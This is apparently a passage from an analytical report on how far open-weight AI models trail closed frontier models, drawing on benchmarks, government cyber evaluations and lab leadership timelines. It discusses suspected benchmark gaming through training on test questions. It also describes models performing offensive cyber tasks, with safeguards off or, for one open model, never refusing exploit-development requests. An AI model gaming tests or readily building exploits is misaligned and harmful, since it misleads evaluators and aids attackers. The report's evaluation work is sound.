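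When the day came, Raschka published the actual figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka used a different index from the one in the chart, so this is not an exact test of Dborin's line. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was also well short of the leaders on the current Intelligence Index, so the lag had not reached zero there either. The flat average of just under five months was a better guide than the line, which put the lag at zero. The actual lag was 93 days, and it had averaged 129 days since late July.

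The line pointed to zero partly because it started near a peak. On yaroslavvb's chart of the same index, the longest lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Epoch AI's index has no such peak. In its October 2025 data, DeepSeek V3 has an ECI of 132.3, and the first closed models to pass that score, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out 105 days before it. If the true lag in December 2024 was three and a half months, it has narrowed little since. Raschka's release-day lags don't fall steadily either. They went from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

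Coding is the exception. Dborin found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a hard test of programming work, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expected open models to stay close only in coding. Anyone can train on the public code on GitHub, and a computer can check whether a program works, which makes it easy to reward a model for good answers during training.

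Closed models still lead in other kinds of work. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, Mozilla gives Claude Fable 5 a rating 92 points above Kimi K3's, so Fable 5 should win about 63% of comparisons between them. Mozilla also reports a test in which models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens (word fragments). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. An index that gives more weight to coding will therefore show the gap closing faster.

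There is better evidence that open-weight models began catching up faster between 2023 and 2024. Cloutier and colleagues compared models on the main tests of each period, scaling the best result on each test to 100. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, averaged 39.9 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and open models took more than a year to close that gap, with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. DeepSeek V3 took only about seven months to nearly equal OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 that December. These results are little evidence about the two years that followed.

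Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and is one of their best-known advocates, thinks talk of a closing gap is overblown. Lambert says a new open-weight model sets off the same discussion every four to six months, while the gap stays at about six months. One would expect this if people mostly look at the lag just after it has dropped. In February 2026, Lambert predicted that the best open models would most likely remain six to nine months behind. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by much less than that, and Ergo by slightly less, at about 5.8 months.

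Since reasoning models arrived, the closed frontier has risen more than twice as fast on Epoch AI's index as before. Open-weight developers have still stayed the same number of months behind, which required them to more than double their own pace. Lambert had expected the gap to widen, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more computing power, data and money for research.

On Mozilla's trend lines, open-weight time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5 months. If extended as in Dborin's exercise, the lines would meet in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. This assumes that both rates hold for another year, and Dborin's line did not hold for the six months it needed to.

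There is less ECI evidence for the last months of 2026. Mozilla puts the gap on 1 September at five points, or 4.3 months at 14 points a year, down from an average of eight points between January and May. But 1 September was only five weeks after the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, and the gap is usually smaller soon after an open-weight release than it is on average over five months. Epoch AI's latest general average is from May, and its autumn estimates cover narrower skills. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In September, they were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The top score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

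## Why estimates of the same gap differ

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. By the end of July, two government institutes and an independent analyst had compared it with older closed models. Their estimates of its lag ranged from three and a half months to nearly seven. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of how well models carry out computer attacks, gives the longest estimate.

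| Source | What it tested | Closed model at the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Four domains combined | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
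| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

All five rows concern the same open-weight model, so the estimates differ because of the tests used and the way analysts turned results into dates. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, vary more widely, from about two months to eight.

### Public and held-out benchmarks

A developer may train on public benchmark questions, either deliberately or because they appear in text collected from the internet. This raises the model's score by more than its ability. A follower whose score is inflated in this way should do worse on held-out benchmarks.

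A 2026 study measured how much later open-weight models reached fixed score thresholds than closed models did, using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Based on about 110 measured lags, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

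The researchers suspect that open-weight developers leave some benchmark questions in their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the public and private benchmarks also differ in subject. The public ones are mostly exam questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, plus some coding. The private ones include abstract puzzles, unusual machine-learning problems, very hard mathematics and METR's long tasks. When the researchers grouped the benchmarks by subject, reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

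These lags are longer partly because of how the study counts them. A new open-weight model often crosses several score thresholds at once, and the study includes the lower ones, which closed models may have crossed long before. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, contributed a lag of about ten months on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although Grok 4, which had beaten its score, was only about six months older. Raschka's lags are shorter partly because they use only the follower's own score. The effect should be strongest on benchmarks whose owners test few open-weight models, because each newly tested model is then likely to cross more thresholds at once. Outsiders can't run the missing tests on a private benchmark because they don't have the questions. The researchers did drop thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the lag much. Claude Opus 4.7 made those judgements, and the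 researchers overruled some of them, each time to restore a lag it had excluded.

Some of the private benchmarks aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and closed models are tested on ARC-AGI through their developers' APIs, so the developers could in principle see the puzzles. If this helped closed models, they crossed some thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the gap looks longer than it is. The figure from public benchmarks is weaker because many of the older scores come from developers. About 70% of the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are from developers' technical reports.

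For these reasons, the estimate of eight to ten months probably slightly overstates the gap on unseen tests. The researchers nevertheless expect the gap to be even longer in real work, because the large closed laboratories have more business customers, more varied data and less need to impress with benchmark scores. They offer this as speculation, though a small test by Epoch AI is consistent with it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research reports and building data tools. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those. Each model attempted each task only once, and the test did not measure the lag in months.

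### Tests chosen by the developer

The two-month estimate of V4 Pro's lag comes from DeepSeek, which reported that its model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI, which scored V4 Pro 199 points below Opus 4.6. That gap means Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task were about three times as high as V4 Pro's.

Few of the individual scores are in dispute. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The disagreement is about which tests to count. The last three benchmarks in this table are ones that DeepSeek's report left out:

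| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security contest problems) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

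PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified both test software engineering. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, has almost the same pair of scores as V4 Pro, so Chinese or open-weight developers training on public tests can't fully explain the difference. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. V4 Pro also did badly on the security contest problems, which CAISI says are public, so questions don't have to be private to be hard for a follower.

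CAISI is part of the American government and could have picked tests that favour American models. It states in the evaluation that it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That rules out a search for V4 Pro's weak points after the scores came in. It doesn't make the suite neutral, since CAISI still decided which subjects to include and gave abstract puzzles as much weight as all of mathematics. Outsiders also can't check PortBench for flaws because it is private.

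V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, but closed models had first reached scores like V4 Pro's only in November 2025, about five months before its release. The best scores on this benchmark rose so fast that a large gap in points was a fairly short gap in time, so the puzzles are not what makes the lag so long. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gives GPT-5.5 85%, while CAISI, which averages the tasks differently, gives it 79%. Comparing CAISI's score for V4 Pro with the foundation's scores for closed models would therefore make V4 Pro look too weak and distort the lag.

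The developer and the government also disagreed about GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which gives the six-month lag.

CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months in May to six in July, but the scores give little evidence of rapid catching up. On the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity that CAISI lists for both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other, and GLM-5.2 was slightly worse on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on the security contest problems, where it scored 39% against V4 Pro's 32%. CAISI nonetheless matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model four months newer than the one it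 had matched to V4 Pro. Between the two estimates, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a new cybersecurity benchmark, so part of the two-month improvement may come from the change of tests.

Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3 were more flattering than DeepSeek's or Z.ai's. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 (then 49 days old) on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol (then a week old) on 19, and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, which means using tools over many steps. None of the 35 tested cybersecurity or the handling of very long texts, and scaling01 found no serious test of pure mathematics. The results are good evidence that Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding and agent work, but they aren't evidence about subjects the benchmarks didn't cover.

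### The subject of the test

The mix of subjects matters just as much in an independent index. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, but more than five months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. The ECI estimate included FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 describes the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability. A company choosing a coding assistant might therefore reasonably care more about the shorter lag.

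Cybersecurity has the most detailed measurements. UK AISI tests it in two ways. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. The easiest need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest need an expert with at least ten years of experience. A model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 from five months earlier.

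The other test uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cybersecurity frontier even when it was released. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this range, outside UK AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months.

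If open-weight models are weaker at sustained planning than at single skills, that could explain why they lag further on longer tasks. UK AISI can't confirm this, because a model that stalls may lack the particular security skill that the step needs or may have lost track of the plan. UK AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

The lag of four to seven months for open-weight models was shorter than the six to ten months UK AISI had found in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. But the closed models that open-weight models had now matched were from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that UK AISI had recorded, and it warned that its result did not predict how quickly open-weight models would make similar gains.

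In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
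| ExploitBench tasks solved at the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's result at the highest level. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

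The institutes did not convert these scores into months, but a comparison with CAISI's earlier results gives a rough minimum lag of twelve weeks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, below the 41% scored by GPT-5.5, a closed model released twelve weeks before Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. The true lag could be much longer. The estimate is also uncertain because Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity rating rests on this one benchmark, whereas the other models had taken several.

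By autumn Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had overtaken it. Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, where the best closed models had reached 171 by then. Barry estimated a gap of six to seven months because 160 falls between the scores of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some scores on this index come from only a few tests, and a difference of two or three points would change which closed model GLM-5.3 matches.

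In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported how a newer open-weight model did on the institute's new ranges, which had stronger defences. On three of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June, though neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, so the lag was four to five months. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July while freely available models had become more capable.

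Estimates differ on whether open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that they are, with an average gap of four months on the general index in early 2026 and six to seven months on the cybersecurity index in October. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. The two organisations used different tests, and "cybersecurity" covers both quick contest problems and attacks that would take a person days.

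### The model at the start of the clock

Estimates also differ because analysts who agree on a model's score can measure its lag from different closed models. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4 but only 71 days after GPT-4o, although those two models' scores differ by only about two ECI points. Since late 2024, the frontier has typically gained two points in less than two months, so measuring from a slightly weaker closed model now changes the lag by weeks instead of a year. Estimates for 2023 and early 2024 are therefore the most sensitive to this choice.

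Estimates also differ because some measure when a rival can first do a kind of task, while others measure when it matches the leader's score. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived less than six months after Anthropic announced it. They meant that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. It was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, since a model can do a kind of task for the first time and still do it less reliably than the leader. Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had defended restricting Mythos Preview as a way to give defenders a head start. Their claim is consistent with a separate evaluation by CAISI, which rated GLM-5.3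 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity on 17 September.

The UK AISI and Epoch AI estimates differ partly because they measure the lag up to different dates. UK AISI counts up to the open-weight model's release, while Mantell and Stewart, in the Epoch AI estimate, count up to the time of writing in late October. By then GPT-5.5, the closed model just above GLM-5.3, was six months old. GPT-5.5 was less than five months old when CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, so by UK AISI's method GLM-5.3's lag was under five months, within UK AISI's range of four to seven.

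### What a gap of 2.7% means

In April 2026, the best-known figure for the gap between Chinese and American AI was 2.7%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model was behind the best American one by that much, according to Stanford University's annual survey of AI. The figure comes from users' votes on Arena, where in March Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

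That percentage has no useful meaning, because Arena uses a rating system like the one in chess, in which only differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction the same but would shrink the gap to 1.6%. The 39 points themselves can be turned into the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model, leaving ties aside:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

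People should prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were equal. The gap is small, but a reader of "2.7%" would probably imagine a smaller one, such as one model getting 97 answers right for every 100 the other gets right.

The Next Web's comparison of the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 is also unsound. The older numbers are differences in benchmark scores and the new one is a fraction of a rating, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much of the gap China closed. Stanford's figure for open-weight models, which rose from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%, has the same problem. If Stanford calculated it in the same way, 3.3% is about 48 rating points, or a 57% chance that people prefer the closed model.

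A small difference in Arena votes is weak evidence of how many months apart two models are. Voters often can't tell which of two good answers is correct, and on easy requests a model that is half a year old may do as well as the newest. The same two models could differ greatly on a task that takes a day. Arena measures which answers people like, so it can't replace estimates of the gap in months, such as CAISI's eight or Epoch AI's four.

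### Hosting, token limits and elicitation

Testers also have to decide how to run each model. A closed model is available only from its developer or a cloud company working with the developer, but an open-weight model can run anywhere, and many firms sell access to the same weights. Evaluators with private questions usually avoid the Chinese developers' own services, which might keep the questions, and use another provider that promises not to store them. This is the practice for WeirdML, METR's time-horizon tests and FrontierMath.

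Some of the outside providers that host open-weight models run them badly. A bug or a wrong setting can lower a model's scores slightly without making its answers look broken, and this is hard to rule out. Poor hosting makes open-weight models seem further behind, mainly on private benchmarks, where evaluators rely most on outside providers. It could partly explain why the estimated gap is four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, though nobody has measured the size of this effect.

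CAISI avoids the problem by downloading the weights and running them itself. For GLM-5.2 it used a compressed version, which stores each weight with less precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. It then checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Poor hosting is therefore unlikely to explain the long lags CAISI reports. But even governments have difficulty running the largest models. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cybersecurity tests on Kimi K3 because of how it had to be hosted.

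Evaluators also limit the number of tokens a model may use on a task. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens on PortBench and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. (Tokens the model writes count in full, and tokens it reads count for much less.) An equal limit puts a model at a disadvantage if it needs more tokens to reach the same answer. scaling01 considers Kimi K3 less token-efficient than its American rivals, and a critic of the joint test suspected that Kimi K3 was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. If so, the test would show a shorter gap without the limit.

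Raising the token limit made no visible difference on the short tasks. UK AISI first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

Giving each model the same budget in dollars rather than tokens would shorten the measured gap wherever extra attempts help. UK AISI calculates that, at the developers' list prices, 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One attempt with Opus therefore costs as much as about 70 with V4 Pro. Extra attempts may not help V4 Pro much on the ranges, though, if it always gets stuck at the same step.

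Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its instructions or the software that lets it use tools. Developers know their own models and do this carefully before they publish scores, while outside evaluators tend to use one standard set-up for every model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, a prompt from Z.ai raised its scores by 5 to 10%. The prompt only told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have fallen behind closed models that score close to 100% on the same contests.

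UK AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly, which would again overstate the lag. Even the two government tests of GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differed, with a score of 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The difference is more than a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 on that benchmark.

For closed models, the most important part of the set-up is whether the safety filters are on. UK AISI and CAISI tested American models with the filters off to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get the models with the filters on, and when a request is blocked, a closed model may be less useful than a weaker one that complies. In a separate CAISI test of ten exploit-development tasks, with the public versions' safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 never refused. The published cybersecurity lags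 therefore overstate how far an attacker using GLM-5.2 is behind one with only ordinary access to a closed model.

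## How long one leading laboratory stays ahead of the others

A laboratory that takes first place among closed models usually keeps it for two weeks to seven months. OpenAI kept it longer with GPT-4, which no rival matched for almost a year. Since GPT-4's release in March 2023, first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has passed among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind eleven times.

### Who has led since GPT-4

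The table shows which laboratory was in first place over time, based on the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 and, for the most recent models, on later announcements. The third column gives the time until a closed model from another laboratory matched the new leader's score. The last column gives the time until another laboratory had the best model, which can take longer because the leader may improve in the meantime.

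| New leader | Date | Matched by a closed rival after | Lost first place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 days | 352 days |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 days | 40 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 days | 72 days |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 days | 84 days |
| OpenAI, o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 165 days | 200 days |
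| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 days | 16 days |
| OpenAI, o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 days | 216 days |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 days | 23 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 126 days | 180 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 to 136 days | 84 to 136 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September or October 2026 | at most 52 days | at most 69 days |
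| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | at most 8 days | tied |

OpenAI led for 1,020 (86%) of the 1,183 days between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic led for 124 days and Google for 39. Google took the lead twice, and each time an OpenAI release overtook it within a month.

GPT-4 stayed ahead for a long time partly because other laboratories progressed slowly. The best 2023 score from another closed laboratory was about 121, for Anthropic's Claude Instant, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The frontier was then rising about six points a year, so the five-point gap was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

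Some changes of leader are too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by a third of a point, but the 90% interval around each score is more than six points wide. Without that change, OpenAI's first lead would have lasted 464 days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The length of the long lead that began with o3 is just as uncertain, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days. If scores within one point count as equal, the rule Epoch AI used for Chinese and American models, the longest lead since GPT-4 is o1-mini's 131 days.

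Refits of the index can also change the order of the models. In an earlier set of scores from Epoch AI, which runs to December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so Google still appeared to lead at the end of the year. In the September 2026 scores, GPT-5.2 is a quarter of a point above Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which the earlier set did not include, is two points above Gemini 3 Pro.

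### Each laboratory's distance from the trend

In early 2026 an analyst estimated how far behind the other laboratories were by drawing a straight line through the best ECI scores since April 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed. The line rises by about 15 points a year. A laboratory's lag is the time since the line reached its model's score. A laboratory can also be ahead of the line, if its model scores higher than the line predicts for that day.

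The first two columns of figures below come from the analyst. The last column repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's September 2026 scores and its slightly flatter trend line, which rises 14 points a year. It uses each laboratory's highest-scoring model on the day of its release.

| Laboratory | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | Best model in the September 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
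| OpenAI | 1.6 ahead (Dec 2024) | 5.7 (Sep 2024) | 1.3 ahead (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) | 6.2 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| xAI | 1.0 (Jul 2025) | 11.5 (Apr 2025) | 7.0 (Grok 4.6) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (Feb 2025) | 7.1 (Feb 2025) | 0.4 ahead (Claude Fable 5) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (Jan 2025) | 11.9 (Dec 2024) | 7.9 (V4 Pro, August version) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (Jul 2025) | 10.0 (Apr 2025) | 6.5 (Qwen 3.8 Max) |
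| Mistral (France) | 4.6 (Jul 2024) | 17.8 (Feb 2026) | 15.1 (Mistral Medium 3.5) |
| Meta | 5.0 (Jul 2024) | 19.5 (Feb 2026) | 7.6 (Muse Spark 1.2) |

As with open-weight models, a company's lag grows between releases and drops when it releases a better model. This is why Google's largest and smallest lags fall in the same month, as do Anthropic's. Anthropic was 7.1 months behind just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 1.2 months behind just after. The ranges therefore depend on how often a company releases models as well as on how good the models are. Meta's lag reached 19.5 months while it had no successor to its Llama models. Measured by the September line, it was six months behind when Muse Spark came out in April 2026.

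A reader of the analysis objected that the ECI probably underrates Anthropic. After general ability, the strongest pattern in Epoch AI's benchmark data separates Claude models from the rest, and a single score can't reflect it. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between Anthropic and its rivals, but a weaker reason to think Anthropic is further ahead, because a single score also leaves out whatever Claude models are unusually bad at.

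A laboratory's position can change within months, as Google's did in 2026. Google was 2.6 months behind the September line when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and its best model that summer was more than six months behind. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon then scored 166 in October, nine points more than Google's early-September model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. That was three points below the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then six weeks old.

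### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

According to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all paying subscribers and through its API on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter gave it a record 174 points, five more than the previous high of 169. At 14 points a year, that margin is a lead of 4.3 months.

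Fable 5.2's lead lasted eight days at most. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described the two as sharing the top of the index.

The division correctly gives the time the frontier takes, at its average pace, to rise by five points. A rival would need the same time to catch up only if its best public model were also its best model in development, and if it then improved at the average pace. OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra almost ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

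Repeating this calculation for every change of leader since reasoning models arrived shows how unreliable it is for any single change. The margin is the new leader's score minus the best score of any other closed laboratory on the day the lead changed.

| New leader | Margin in points | Margin in months, at 14 points a year | Months until a closed rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
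| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| o3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 2.6 | at most 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 4.3 | at most 0.3 |

Dividing the margin by the yearly slope misjudged the lead by a factor of more than two in six of the eight cases, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimates average 2.7 months, close to the actual average of about three. The method therefore describes the typical lead over several years fairly well, but it is a poor way to predict how long the newest lead will last.

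OpenAI matched both of Google's leading models much sooner than the margins implied, while rivals took much longer than implied to match OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro. One explanation for this pattern is that OpenAI had stronger models in reserve and released them when a competitor passed it. The dates fit that explanation, but they would also fit if OpenAI simply released new models more often.

Score revisions are another source of error. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By 23 October, Epoch AI had raised these scores to 169 and 166. Anyone who compared Fable 5.2's 174 with Astra's original 166 would have calculated a lead of nearly seven months.

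The two companies can tie on the general index and still differ in individual subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics scale but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Its successor seems to have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the November models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering, and they called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

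### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In the cases so far, the leader sold its best model to anyone who would pay. In April 2026, Anthropic instead gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use the model to secure their own software. The ability to find weak points helps attackers as well as defenders, so the plan was to give defenders a head start.

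Outsiders could not test how large the leap was, and some suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a security flaw in code from exploiting it, which means building an attack that uses the flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but it was unclear whether the model was of much more practical use in finding them. The evidence was therefore stronger for the skill that would help attackers more, since defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws. This is an argument for restricting the model, but also a reason to doubt how much the organisations chosen for Glasswing gained.

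Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend but less far ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers among the public on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview came out. GPT-5.5 has 162 points on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and Mythos Preview has 165. OpenAI had overtaken Mythos Preview by 23 October at the latest, with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 171. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser, where GPT-5.5 had scored 41%.

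Anthropic restricted general access for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic has since kept this division. With version 5.2, it sold Fable to the public and reserved Mythos, the same model without those safeguards, for vetted groups. Ordinary customers soon had most of the model's general ability, but Anthropic still controlled who could use its full hacking ability.

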